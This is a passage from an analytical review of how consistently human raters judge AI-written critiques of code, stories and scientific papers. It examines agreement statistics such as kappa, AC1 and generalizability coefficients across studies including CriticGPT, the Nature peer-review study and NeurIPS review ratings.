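To separate the two effects, researchers would have to show raters the same critiques of the same code with and without the description, but McAleese and colleagues compared different sets of code. Their planted bugs were also more severe, on average, than those contractors had caught in ordinary ChatGPT output, which probably made it easier for raters to agree that a critique should have mentioned them.

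For most of the training data, the contractor who had planted the bug also rated the critiques, comparing three AI-written ones with a fourth made from their own description of the bug. These contractors knew exactly what a critique should catch, but they had a stake in the comparison. They typically rated their own critiques higher than independent raters did, though they occasionally judged an AI-written one more helpful or comprehensive. When testing the finished critic, the researchers made sure that nobody rated their own work.

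If contractors only overrated their own critique, the order of the three AI-written ones would not change. It could change if they also favoured AI critiques that described the bug the way they had. The researchers don't report a test of this, and it would be hard to detect from agreement figures if each bug had only one author.

McAleese and colleagues also trained critics only on comparisons of critiques of unmodified code. These critics did much worse at finding both planted and naturally occurring bugs. The researchers suspect that low agreement among raters led to a worse reward model. That is plausible, since a reward model cannot learn a preference that raters do not consistently express.

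The result is good evidence that planted bugs helped with training, but weaker evidence that they helped by raising agreement, because there are other possible explanations. Much unmodified code contains no severe bug, so even perfectly consistent raters would have had less to teach the critic. Most of the training data came from code with planted bugs, so leaving it out may also have left too little data. The team compared these critics using automated ratings from GPT-4, without a separate human evaluation.

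Planted bugs made the ratings more reliable partly by narrowing the set of errors being rated, but the trained critic learned to concentrate on that set. Before the researchers added the search over many sampled critiques, the critic tended to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

### What raters of story feedback agree about

In *Help Me Write a Story*, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind measured agreement on seven separate questions. They made three damaged versions of each of 326 short stories. They swapped two neighbouring sentences in one, deleted a sentence from another, and machine-translated the third into German and back ten times. Eight language models then wrote feedback on the damaged and original stories.

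Three people rated each of 1,920 pieces of feedback. The 64 raters had completed a tutorial and passed a quiz on three stories. Before seeing the AI's feedback, they wrote their own, which made them read the story and form a view of its problems. They spent a median of 82 seconds on each example.

The table shows how similar two raters' answers were on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. For yes-or-no questions, this equals percent agreement. The last column roughly estimates the reliability of the average of three raters' answers, using the Spearman–Brown formula, 3α / (1 + 2α).

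| Question | Average similarity | Krippendorff's alpha | Estimated reliability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the feedback call the story perfect, suggest changes, or do both? | .99 | .95 | .98 |
| Is it specific to this story? | .89 | .61 | .82 |
| Is it feedback on the story at all? | .95 | .49 | .74 |
| Does it address a real weakness? | .80 | .40 | .67 |
| Does it match the damage done to the story? | .79 | .40 | .67 |
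| Does it address the biggest problem? | .68 | .33 | .60 |
| If it calls the story perfect, do you agree? | .58 | .15 | .35 |

The first question took little judgment. The researchers had told the models to write "The text is perfect as-is" if they found no problems, so raters mostly had to check for that sentence. It is also fairly easy to see whether feedback is specific to a story, since it may name a character or quote a line. Raters agreed less about whether the feedback was right, which depends on the quality of the story. When they had to say whether a story that the AI had called perfect was good enough, two raters gave the same answer only 58% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

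Alpha drops when one answer dominates, and nearly all the output was genuine feedback, so the alpha of .49 in the third row does not mean that people struggled to recognise feedback.

The alpha of .33 for the biggest problem may overstate how much the raters agreed. Raters could answer that the feedback addressed the biggest problem, that it did not, or that they saw no big problem in the story. Rashkin and colleagues scored both of the last two answers as 0, so a rater who thought the story was fine counted as agreeing with one who thought the AI had missed a serious flaw.

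The researchers' quality control may also have raised the figures. After every batch, they checked how closely each rater agreed with the others and how long the rater took, then graded the outliers' work by hand. They had other people redo about 360 responses from raters who failed the check. Removing careless raters was reasonable because they add noise, but raters with unusual yet defensible standards would also have drawn extra scrutiny.

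The ratings on the question about damage complicate the CriticGPT result. As in that study, the raters had a known flaw to check against, because they saw both the original story and the damaged one. Yet alpha for this question was .40, no higher than for the question of whether the feedback addressed a real weakness.

The difference is probably in how easily raters could match a critique to the flaw. CriticGPT's raters had a written description of one bug and had to decide whether a critique pointed it out. The story raters had to compare two versions of a text and decide whether the changes were *related* to the suggestions, with "somewhat" as an option. If a story has lost the sentence explaining why a character was afraid, and the feedback asks for "more emotional detail", raters could reasonably disagree about whether that is a match. A reference flaw seems to help most when raters have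 a clear rule for what counts as catching it.

### Why the biggest problem is hard to agree on

A rater has to know the other problems to decide whether a critique found the biggest one, so two raters with the same standards may disagree if they noticed different flaws.

People notice different flaws. In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, contractors found something to criticise in 54% of the model's summaries without AI help and in 78% with it. A rater who saw nothing wrong with a summary can hardly fault a critique for missing a flaw in it. Expertise reduces this problem but may not remove it. The scientists who rated criticisms of papers for Kim and colleagues also agreed more often on whether a criticism was correct than on whether it was significant.

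Developers training a critic want it to find important flaws, but raters are most consistent when judging whether a critique is specific or mentions a flaw that somebody has already found. McAleese and colleagues trained their reward model on the overall rating, which combines these judgments with ones about how important the flaws are.

### Code review by experienced developers

Raters with more relevant expertise do not always agree much more. For *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) collected pull requests (proposed changes to a program) known to have introduced a bug. Three expert developers independently labelled 60 comments from an AI reviewer as catching the known bug, making another valid suggestion, or being noise. Agreement between pairs of experts ranged from .48 to .75, so a team that hired only two of them could have reported either modest or fairly good agreement,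 depending on the pair.

The developer can check a comment against the known bug, but must still judge whether a comment about anything else is a valid suggestion or a waste of time. Pereira and colleagues focused their benchmark on verifiable defects partly because they consider style subjective.

Raters agreed more on a factual question in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), a study of automated code reviewers on GitHub. They sorted 150 comments by whether each contained a concrete suggestion and, if so, how far the developer's later changes addressed it. Cohen's kappa was .67 for AI comments on whole files, .73 for AI comments on individual blocks of changes, and .76 for human comments. These differences may be due to chance, since there were only about 50 comments of each kind. The study counted a comment as "valid" if it made a suggestion a developer could act on, so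 raters did not have to judge whether acting on it was wise.

Some much higher figures for code review measure agreement between people and automated raters, not between people. *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports Krippendorff's alphas between human annotators and GPT-5.1 of .94 for the relevance of a comment, .95 for its conciseness and .87 for its clarity. Two of the paper's authors had labelled 200 comments, and a third had settled their disagreements. This comparison can support using the model as a rater, but it can't show how far two people differ, because the human disagreements had already been settled. Similarly, the kappa of .71 in *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) measures agreement between experts and an automated judge on whether a developer's later changes matched an AI tool's suggestion.

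Studies of this kind often have few raters, which matters even when the raters agree. In *Issue-Oriented Agent-Based Framework for Automated Review Comment Generation* (2025), two evaluators rated comments that five systems wrote on 384 code samples. Both rated 100 of the samples, and each rated another 142 alone. With only two evaluators, one person's consistent preference for a system's style could sway the comparison, however many samples they rated.

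### Tasks and occasions in the agreement figures

The alphas for story feedback measure how well raters distinguish between pieces of feedback drawn from the whole collection, which includes different stories and very different models. On whether the feedback addressed a real weakness, the two oldest models averaged .29 and .32 out of 1, while the other six averaged between .73 and .83. Raters also gave higher scores to feedback on back-translated stories (.77) than on undamaged ones (.63).

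Quality differences between models raise alpha, because raters easily agree that a garbled response from a weak model is worse than a sensible one from a strong model. A developer choosing between two good critiques of the same story can't rely on such differences, so the reliability of a single rating could be well below .40 for that decision. Reliability could be much higher than .40 for ranking the eight models, since each model's average comes from 240 pieces of feedback with three raters each. The study did not report the variance components needed to calculate either reliability.

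Unlike the alpha of .40 from the story study, the CriticGPT figures for overall preference come from side-by-side comparisons, in which task difficulty and rater severity cancel out. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that raters find one kind of critique easier to judge than the other.

None of these studies separates lasting disagreement between raters from each rater's inconsistency over time. The 58% agreement about supposedly perfect stories may come from raters having different standards, which clearer instructions might bring closer together. It may also come from raters applying a shared standard inconsistently, in which case more time per story or more ratings might help more.

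### Whether highly rated critiques are useful

An early dataset shows why similar average ratings are not enough. In *Digital Socrates* (Gu, Tafjord and Clark, 2023), crowd workers rated AI critiques of language models' explanations of their answers to multiple-choice questions. The scale ran from 0 to 3, with no middle option, so workers had to decide whether a critique was acceptable. They assessed each explanation themselves before seeing the critique, so that it wouldn't sway them. They rated 92% of GPT-4's critiques as good (a 2 or a 3), and between 75% and 82% of those from two smaller models the researchers had trained.

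Gu and colleagues cite as a sign of quality that experts, two of the paper's authors, rated 86% of critiques as good, which is comparable to the workers' 92%. But two groups can approve of similar shares without approving of the same critiques. Even if both had rated the same 100 critiques, they could have agreed on as many as 94 or as few as 78, slightly fewer than the 80 expected by chance. They would have agreed on 94 if the experts had also rejected all 8 critiques that the workers rejected, and on 78 if the experts' 14 rejections had included none of those 8.

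The paper's figures for agreement among workers concern the explanations, not the critiques. In 92% of cases at least two workers named the same kind of flaw, and in 89% all the workers' scores for an explanation were within one point of their mean on a scale from 0 to 5. Both measures are easy to satisfy. In one part of the training data, each critique had only one rater, so agreement about those critiques could not be measured.

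Raters can also agree for the wrong reason. In *On Assessing the Relevance of Code Reviews Authored by Generative Models* (2025), judges ranked AI-written comments above human ones, although they were told to ignore style. The authors warn that smoother writing may still have influenced the result, and suggest having an AI polish the human comments before a future comparison.

Some evidence suggests that experts' ratings track practical usefulness. Zhang and colleagues had experts assess 150 comments from AI reviewers without seeing how the developers had responded. The experts judged that 60.7% of the comments identified real issues. Across 11 tools, their ratings had a rank correlation of .69 with the share of each tool's suggestions that developers acted on. This result is encouraging for comparing tools, but it rests on an average of about 14 comments per tool and provides little evidence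 about whether an expert can tell which of two comments is better. Developers may also act on easy suggestions more readily than on important ones.

McAleese and colleagues report two results on whether critiques improve people's judgment of the answers themselves. In the first, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, contractors looked at the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they indicated that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got similarly low ratings.

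The critiques probably exposed many real errors. But the two percentages come from different sets of answers, because the first includes only answers in which CriticGPT claimed to find a problem. Without an independent check of the answers, it is impossible to tell how many contractors recognized a real error and how many were persuaded to report one that wasn't there.

The second result comes from programming-competition problems, where tests show which programs are correct. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors one correct and one incorrect program for the same problem, along with an AI critique of each. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and could not run the code. The critiques did not help them significantly.

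The researchers think the critic was too weak for the task. The model had needed many attempts to solve such hard problems, while the critic had one attempt at each program and missed the bugs. The critic was also an early version, from 2024 or before, so a current one might well do better. The same team had found that contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human-written ones in 63% of comparisons on code with naturally occurring errors. Raters can sincerely and consistently prefer one critique to another even if neither would help anyone pick the right program.

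## Scientists rating AI-written reviews of papers

Contractors may disagree about critiques partly because they know too little about the work being critiqued. Kim and colleagues reduced this problem by giving each paper to a scientist who worked in its field. The 82 papers came from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*, and ranged from particle physics to neurology. The journals had published the original peer reviews, so the scientists could rate human criticisms alongside those of three AI agents, built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, all of which newer models have since replaced.

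Of the 45 scientists, 23 were faculty members, nine were PhD students, and the rest were postdocs or research scientists. Each received a list of ten papers and picked those they felt qualified to judge. They were given written instructions but no training session, and the rating sheet showed which reviews came from an AI.

A criticism counted as correct only if every part of its main point was right and clearly stated, so a true but unclear criticism got the same label as a false one. The AI agents could make at most five criticisms per paper. They had instructions to raise only major issues and to quote evidence from the paper, its code or the literature. The human reviewers had no such limits and averaged 8.8 criticisms per review, compared with 4.2 for the agents.

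### Where two scientists agreed

For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently rated every criticism, 908 in all.

| Question | Written by | Criticisms | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | Humans | 568 | 84.7% | .12 | .81 |
| | AI | 340 | 87.6% | .47 | .84 |
| How significant is it? | Humans | 470 | 60.2% | .34 | .43 |
| | AI | 273 | 59.3% | .22 | .45 |
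| Is the evidence sufficient? | Humans | 353 | 83.9% | .06 | .81 |
| | AI | 230 | 94.3% | .29 | .94 |

The counts shrink because a criticism that failed one question did not go on to the next.

The agreement column suggests that experts mostly agree about whether a criticism is correct but agree much less about whether it matters. For human criticisms, the kappa column suggests that they agree more about whether a criticism matters than about whether it is correct. On a common scale for these coefficients, the scientists' agreement on the correctness of human criticisms is "slight" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1.

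### How 85% agreement gives a kappa of .12

Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the chance agreement, pₑ, for human criticisms:

pₑ = (pₒ − κ) / (1 − κ) = (.847 − .12) / (1 − .12) = .826.

The scientists agreed on 85% of the criticisms, which is hardly better than chance. If both accepted the same share p of the criticisms, then p² + (1 − p)² = .826, which makes p about .90. Two people who each accepted 90% of the criticisms at random would agree on about 83% of them.

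AC1 uses the same data but estimates chance agreement as 2p(1 − p), or .174. The resulting coefficient is (.847 − .174) / (1 − .174), or about .81. When nearly all labels are the same, kappa's estimate of chance agreement approaches 1 and AC1's approaches 0, so the two coefficients diverge.

The published percentages and totals also imply how many criticisms the scientists accepted or rejected together.

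| Verdicts of the two scientists | Human criticisms | AI criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Both "correct" | 470 | 273 |
| One "correct", one "not correct" | 87 | 42 |
| Both "not correct" | 11 | 25 |

Scientists rejected human criticisms 109 times, counting each scientist's verdict separately. In 22 of those cases (20%), the other scientist also rejected the criticism, against about 10% expected by chance. Kappa is the excess over chance divided by the largest possible excess: (.202 − .096) / (1 − .096) = .12. For AI criticisms, the other scientist also rejected the criticism in 50 of 92 cases (54%), against 14% expected by chance.

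Kim and colleagues prefer AC1 and conclude that judgments of correctness are largely stable. That conclusion is fair for acceptances, since a second scientist confirmed more than 90% of them, whether a human or an AI had written the criticism. But it is misleading for anyone using the ratings to find errors. If a developer discarded every human-written criticism that one scientist had rejected, a second scientist would have kept about four in five of them.

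### Are AI criticisms easier to judge?

The higher kappa for AI criticisms (.47, compared with .12 for human ones) could mean that scientists judge them more consistently. Different acceptance rates could also produce a gap, because kappa falls as labels become more lopsided, but the rates are similar, at about 90% for human criticisms and 86% for AI ones.

By a rough calculation, the higher acceptance rate for human criticisms explains little of the difference in kappa. The calculation assumes that scientists' opinions of a criticism are continuous and normally distributed, and that each scientist rejects criticisms below some cut-off. Two scientists' opinions would then correlate at about .3 for human criticisms and .75 for AI ones. If the correlation had been .75 for both, the higher acceptance rate for human criticisms would have lowered kappa only from .47 to about .45. The scientists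 do seem to have agreed more about which AI criticisms were wrong than about which human ones were, but the size of the gap is uncertain because it depends on 36 criticisms that both scientists rejected.

One likely reason is that many of the AI's errors were easy to check. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a paper on air quality had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, and the scientist replied with the line numbers where the paper does so. The scientists' comments include 37 complaints that an AI had called something missing when it was in the paper, and two raters who both find the passage will reject such a criticism.

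Human criticisms were often harder to judge as right or wrong. In one that the researchers reproduce, the reviewer asks whether the author would advise using certain other quantum chemistry methods, and it is unclear what would make such a question incorrect. The AI criticisms stated a main point and then the evidence for it, so raters knew what to check.

The labels on the rating sheet may also explain the result. If scientists looked harder for mistakes in reviews that they knew came from an AI, they would have found more of the same mistakes. To separate this from the other explanations, researchers would need to repeat the study without letting raters know who wrote each review. They would also need to rewrite the AI reviews, because raters could recognize them by their format.

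### Disagreement about significance

On significance the order reverses, with a kappa of .34 for human criticisms and .22 for AI ones, although the scientists agreed on about 60% of both. Here the difference does come largely from the AI criticisms' ratings being concentrated in one category. The agents had been told to raise only major issues, and scientists gave the top rating to 66% of the AI criticisms they judged correct, compared with 53% for the human reviewer they considered the paper's best and 38% for the one they considered its worst. The agreement expected by chance was therefore about 48% for AI criticisms and 40% for human ones.

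One scientist's rating is less reliable for choosing among an AI's criticisms when the AI has already left out trivial points, because the remaining choices depend on finer distinctions.

Standards of importance also vary by field. GPT-5.2 objected that a particle-physics paper did not document its analysis well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. The scientist agreed that the information was missing but called the objection irrelevant, because CERN keeps such material internal and does not expect authors to publish it. A rater from a field where authors routinely share everything might have called the same objection significant. Of 260 comments about weaknesses in the AI reviews, 54 were about ignorance of a field's norms and 46 were about demands that were too harsh or out of scope. The scientists' most frequent complaints were therefore about importance, the question on which they agreed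 least.

Seeing the other reviews may also have affected the ratings. One scientist who approved of an AI's criticism noted that a human reviewer had raised the point too. Correct AI criticisms got the top rating 63.5% of the time when a human reviewer had also raised the point, and 57.6% of the time when none had. Kim and colleagues infer that the points humans missed tended to be less important. They may be right, but a point could also seem more important to a rater who had just read it in another review.

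### Did GPT-5.2 beat the best human reviewer?

In the study's main comparison, a criticism gets full marks if the scientist considers it correct, gives it the top rating for significance and finds the evidence sufficient. On average, 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms of a paper got full marks, compared with 48.2% for the paper's top-rated human reviewer (p = .009). Claude Opus 4.5 (53.1%) and Gemini 3.0 Pro (50.2%) did not differ significantly from the top-rated human reviewer.

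The double-rated papers allow a rough estimate of how repeatable such a verdict is. Both scientists gave full marks to 277 of the 908 criticisms, or 30.5%. Across the whole study, scientists gave full marks to about 46% of criticisms from the AI agents and each paper's best and worst human reviewers. If the rate was similar in the double-rated papers, when one scientist gave a criticism full marks, the other did too about two-thirds of the time. On the same assumption, the two scientists agreed on whether to give full marks for about 69% of criticisms, with a kappa of about .37.

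This much random disagreement does not seriously threaten the result. A scientist's random errors affect the ratings of both reviewers, which pulls the two percentages closer together. The errors also make results vary more from paper to paper, but the test accounts for that variation. It compares the two reviewers on each of 81 papers and estimates GPT-5.2's lead at 11.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 20.3). A strict scientist lowers both percentages, because the same scientist rated all the reviews of a paper.

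A scientist's general liking or dislike for AI reviews does not cancel out in this way. Fifty-five papers had one rater each, the other 27 had two, and a typical scientist rated two or three papers. The test treats the papers as independent and does not account for who rated them. If, in the extreme case, each scientist's attitude to AI decided the result on all of their papers, there would be about 45 independent results instead of 81. The standard error would rise by about a third, from 4.3 to 5.8 points, and the lead would be borderline statistically significant. Real attitudes are unlikely to be that decisive, so the lead probably remains significant.

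Kim and colleagues also fitted a model that gives each paper its own baseline, in which differences between papers account for about a quarter of the variation. Most papers had only one rater, so that quarter also includes differences in how strict the scientists were. The model produces smaller p-values than the paired test, but it assumes that the criticisms of a paper are independent once the baseline is removed. That assumption fails if a scientist was consistently harder on one reviewer, so the paired test is safer to rely on.

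The measure's criteria are a bigger concern than noise. GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct less often than the best human reviewer's (86.2% against 92.3%), and it leads mainly because a larger share of them were rated significant. If marginally significant criticisms also counted, its lead would fall from about 11 points to 5, with pooled shares of about 78% for GPT-5.2 and 73% for the human.

Scoring by percentage also favors reviewers who leave out minor points. A human who makes three excellent criticisms and then lists six typos scores worse than one who stops after the third. The researchers describe the five-criticism limit as a stricter bar for the AI, but the limit and the instruction to skip minor issues probably raised its percentage. In total, scientists gave full marks 544 times to criticisms from the top-rated human reviewers and 259 times to GPT-5.2's.

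The scientists also judged each paper's reviews overall, and rated GPT-5.2's review as good as or better than the best human's in 48.6% of cases. The figures for the other two agents were 32.1% and 30.3%, so these verdicts support ranking GPT-5.2 above them, but not above the best human. The comparison favored the humans, because the scientists chose the best human reviewer separately for each paper, after reading the reviews, while GPT-5.2 was compared on all of them.

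The result is therefore decent evidence that scientists thought a larger share of GPT-5.2's criticisms deserved serious attention from an author, but much weaker evidence that GPT-5.2 wrote better reviews.

### How close the rater is to the subject

A scientist can work in a paper's field and still be unable to check a particular criticism. One of the scientists judged three of Gemini's criticisms correct, but commented that they were not an expert in the analysis procedure and that the critique seemed reasonable. If two scientists judge a criticism correct because it seems reasonable, their agreement shows only that both find it plausible.

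*ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) offers some direct evidence on expertise, though it studied human-written reviews. Fifteen graduate students looked for misinformed points in reviews of 40 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. A point counted as misinformed if it was a criticism based on a false premise or a question the paper already answered. The students worked in five groups of three, and each group was given eight papers relevant to all its members. They rated the points independently on a 5-point scale, then rechecked those on which their scores differed by two or more, without seeing each other's scores.

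After the recheck, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from .25 to .66, with a median of .49. The researchers recorded how close each paper was to each rater's own work, from 1 (no clear connection) to 5 (the same subtopic). The table shows the average score for the member of each group whose work was least close to the papers.

| Group's topic | Relevance score of the furthest member | Mean publications per rater | Alpha |
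|---|---|---|---|
| Time series | 4.25 | 5.3 | .66 |
| Reasoning and compression in language models | 3.88 | 1.3 | .58 |
| Language and vision-language models | 3.88 | 6.7 | .49 |
| Image generation | 3.50 | 3.0 | .36 |
| Prompting of language models | 3.13 | 3.3 | .25 |

Agreement was lowest in the two groups that had one rater less familiar with the subtopic than the others, and the researchers traced most of the disagreements to those two raters. Knowing the subtopic seems to have mattered more than research experience, since the group with the fewest publications had the second-highest alpha. But there were only five groups, and each rated different papers, so some of the difference may come from how hard the reviews were to judge. If the pattern is real, one poorly matched rater out of three can cause much of the measured disagreement, and it would be worth replacing that rater before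 collecting more ratings.

Agreement also varied with the type of criticism. The median alpha was .55 for questions, .46 for weaknesses with supporting reasons and .39 for bare claims, such as one that a paper's findings were "somewhat trivial". Raters sometimes disagreed even about questions. For example, a reviewer asked whether a method for language models could be run several times and the most common action chosen. Two raters scored the question 2, meaning that the paper largely answered it, and the third scored it 5.

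In a pilot, Ryu and colleagues let three raters use their own criteria for a bad review point. When one rater called a point minor, unclear or out of scope, the other two usually disagreed. But at least two raters usually agreed when a point was based on a misunderstanding of the paper or raised a question that the paper already answered. The researchers kept only these last two criteria, which made agreement more likely because raters no longer had to judge a point's importance.

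They also noticed that raters disagreed when a weakness combined true and false premises, because each rater weighed the premises differently. The leap-year critique combines them too, since it is right about 2100 and wrong about 2032. To address this, they split each argument into its premises, including unstated ones, and had people rate those. Human labels then matched language models' scores better. For GPT-5, weighted kappa rose from .18 for whole arguments to .35 for scores built up from premises. The increase is encouraging, but it measures agreement between people and models, so it does not show that people agreed more with each other.

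### Narrower questions and AI raters

A later study obtained higher agreement by asking only about soundness. In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) had three PhD students rate 226 human- and AI-written criticisms of seven ICLR papers. The students scored whether each criticism was sound, how directly it challenged one of the paper's main claims, and how seriously it undermined that claim. The researchers combined these scores into a yes-or-no label for high quality.

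Two raters' "high-quality" labels had an average Spearman correlation of .597. For yes-or-no labels, this equals Cohen's kappa if both raters approve the same share of criticisms, so it can be compared with the rough estimate of .37 for full marks from the scientists. The correlation was .640 for soundness alone and .557 for severity, which fits the pattern that raters agree less on whether a criticism is important than on whether it is true.

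The correlation was probably higher partly because the researchers had removed criticisms that relied on outside literature or concerned anything other than soundness, and because the raters had chosen the seven papers themselves. The criticisms probably also varied more in soundness, which would raise the correlation. GPT-5.4 labelled 45% of the full dataset of 23,000 criticisms unsound, whereas the scientists in the *Nature* study rejected only 10% to 14% of theirs. The higher correlation therefore doesn't show that PhD students are better raters than senior scientists.

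GPT-5.4's labels correlated with individual students' labels at .624 on average, slightly above the .597 between students. Ryu and colleagues take this as support for using the model to label their training data. It suggests the model is about as good as one more student. The average labels of a very large panel of such students would do better, correlating with each individual's labels at about √.597, or .77.

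AI raters also agree with an individual scientist almost as often as a second scientist does. Kim and colleagues had three models, including Claude Opus 4.7, rate the 908 criticisms that two scientists had rated. On significance, the models agreed with the first scientist on 54% to 57% of criticisms, compared with 60% for the second scientist. But the models agreed with one another on 85% to 89%. They seem to share a standard of importance that the scientists only partly share, and it is unclear which standard is better. A panel of three such models would produce very repeatable ratings, but those ratings would not be much closer to the scientists' than a single model's.

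*PaperCritic* shows why automated grading still needs a human check, and how weak the evidence from a small check can be. According to automated grading, the project's small critic model outperformed much larger models, including Claude Opus 5. In the human check, seven experts each compared the small model's review of a paper with one by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and five preferred the small model's. If the experts had chosen at random, the small model would have won at least five of the seven comparisons about 23% of the time. Each expert also judged a different paper, so a preference could reflect the paper, the expert or the two reviews. Ryu and colleagues call the comparison exploratory, which seems right.

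### Ratings of whole reviews

Raters who score a review as a whole must again decide how to combine its good and bad points, and their ratings depend heavily on the instructions. Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, wanted human ratings to validate an automatic measure of conference review quality. They sampled 100 reviews that other researchers had already rated, but agreement was low when they reused the earlier instructions. They then wrote new instructions that split quality into six numerical ratings, had experts in language technology rate the same reviews again, and averaged the six ratings into an overall score.

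The automatic measure correlated at .6 with the original ratings and between .5 and .8 with the new ones, so it matches people's judgments of a good review moderately well under both sets of instructions. However, it is built from features such as length, the number of requests and the number of references to specific parts of the paper. People can assess these features from the review alone, which makes them easier to rate consistently, but a long and specific review can still be wrong about the paper. A critic trained to score well on such features might appear more thorough without finding more real problems.

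The organisers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, gave an AI-written review to each of its 22,977 main-track submissions and then surveyed authors and programme committee members. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, respondents found the AI reviews useful and preferred them to human reviews on some points, including technical accuracy. The survey covers far more papers than any of the rating studies, but respondents' approval doesn't show that their judgments are reliable. Authors judge reviews of their own work, and they tend to prefer favourable ones. To find out how much of the approval reflects the quality of the reviews, several people with no stake in a paper would have to rate the same reviews of it.

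## Ratings of human-written reviews and feedback

In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) collected 24,638 ratings of 9,870 human-written reviews at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference. They estimated how much of the variation in ratings came from the reviews and how much from the raters. Few studies of AI-written critiques have tried to do this.

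### How the NeurIPS evaluators rated reviews

The 7,740 evaluators were volunteers. Of these, 3,429 were authors who rated the reviews of their own papers, and 2,395 were reviewers who rated the other reviews of a paper they had reviewed. Another 493 were meta-reviewers, who oversee the reviewing of several papers. The remaining 1,423 were external evaluators, who knew the subject but had not handled the paper. All the evaluators had both the paper and the reviews.

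They scored each review from 1 (very low) to 7 (exceptional), and each point on the scale had a description. For example, a 3 was for a review with a serious flaw in one respect, and a 4 was for an acceptable review in which nothing stood out. They also said how much they agreed with four statements: that the review showed an adequate understanding of the paper, covered everything it should, supported its judgments and gave constructive feedback.

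Goldberg and colleagues measured agreement using every case in which two people had rated the same two reviews. They left out ties and counted how often the two people ranked the reviews in opposite orders. This happened in 28% to 32% of cases, depending on the question, compared with the 50% expected from random scoring.

Evaluators disagreed about as much on the four statements as on the overall score. Raters of AI-written critiques agreed more when the questions were narrower, but these statements are still broad. To judge whether a review covers everything it should, for example, an evaluator has to decide what the paper's main problems are.

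### How much of a score reflects the review

Goldberg and colleagues also fitted a simple model to the overall scores:

score = review quality + evaluator offset + residual.

Quality is the score the average evaluator would give the review, the offset is the evaluator's severity or leniency, and the residual is everything else. The estimated variance of quality was .581. Relative to that, the variance of the offsets was between .43 and .46 for most evaluators and .78 for authors, and the residual variance was 1.467.

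For a reviewer, the total variance is therefore 1 + .432 + 1.467 = 2.899 times the quality variance, so quality accounts for 1/2.899, or 34%, of the total.

| Evaluator | Review quality | Severity | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer of the same paper | 34% | 15% | 51% |
| External evaluator | 34% | 15% | 50% |
| Meta-reviewer | 34% | 16% | 50% |
| Author of the paper | 31% | 24% | 45% |

So about two-thirds of the variation in single ratings is unrelated to how good the average evaluator would consider the review. A single rating typically differs from the average evaluator's by about 1 point (a standard deviation of 1.05), while the reviews differ from each other by less (a standard deviation of .76). If one review really is a point better than another, a single evaluator would put them in the right order about 78% of the time, and the average of three evaluators would do so about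 91% of the time.

Reviewers' verdicts on papers are also inconsistent. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) found a mean reliability of .34 across studies of journals. At NeurIPS, though, severity seems to be a bigger problem in rating reviews than in rating papers. Goldberg and colleagues describe the two as similar in their abstract, but when earlier researchers fitted the same model to paper scores from the 2014 conference, severity variance was only .19 times the quality variance.

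A D study shows how many evaluators would be enough. For reviewers, the generalizability coefficient with n evaluators is 1 / (1 + 1.467/n). The dependability coefficient is lower, at 1 / (1 + 1.899/n), because it also counts differences in evaluators' severity as error.

| Reviewers per review | Generalizability (order only) | Dependability (level of the score) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .41 | .34 |
| 3 | .67 | .61 |
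| 6 | .80 | .76 |
| 8 | .85 | .81 |

To rank reviews with a reliability coefficient of .80, a common minimum for high-stakes tests, a conference would need six evaluators who all rated the same reviews. To reward every review above a fixed score, it would need eight. The study averaged two and a half ratings per review.

### Checking the model against the disagreements

The variance components give a single-rater generalizability coefficient of .41, which predicts that two raters will put the same two critiques in opposite orders about 37% of the time. The observed rate was around 30%.

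Ties probably explain most of the gap. Evaluators tend to give the same score to two reviews that seem close in quality, and they would have disagreed most often on those pairs if forced to choose. Goldberg and colleagues left out ties, which made up 29% of pairs of overall scores. Rounding the model's scores to whole numbers and discarding ties in the same way lowers its prediction to roughly 30%.

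This check is reassuring but not strict, because the observed rate combines all four kinds of evaluator. Some of the agreement may also come from co-authors, who share a reason to prefer reviews that recommended accepting their paper.

### What the offset and the residual hide

The model has no term for the paper, and evaluators rated reviews of only one paper, except for authors, who could rate reviews of two. An evaluator who gave every review a low score may have been strict, or may have thought that the paper had attracted poor reviews. The model's severity offset includes both effects. For authors, the offset may reflect how the paper fared as much as how strict the author was, since an author whose paper every reviewer disliked may give all of the reviews low scores.

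The model also assumes that the residual is the same size for everyone. If an author's opinion of a review depends partly on whether it was favourable, authors' residual is probably larger than average, and the true share of quality in their ratings is below 31%.

Leaving the paper out of the analysis also matters when choosing the best review of a single paper. The quality variance of .581 includes any differences in average review quality between papers, which don't help distinguish reviews of the same paper. If those differences made up a quarter of the variance, the coefficient for choosing with three evaluators would fall from .67 to .61.

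There is no term for occasion either, because everyone rated each review once, so the residual also includes any inconsistency over time.

### Do evaluators weigh the criteria differently?

Two people may agree about a review's strengths and weaknesses and still weigh them differently. To see how much this matters, Goldberg and colleagues looked for the function of the four criterion scores that best predicted the overall score, requiring only that a higher score on one criterion never lower the prediction. The overall scores differed from the predictions by .45 points on average. For scores of papers at the same conference, converted to a seven-point scale, the average difference was .40.

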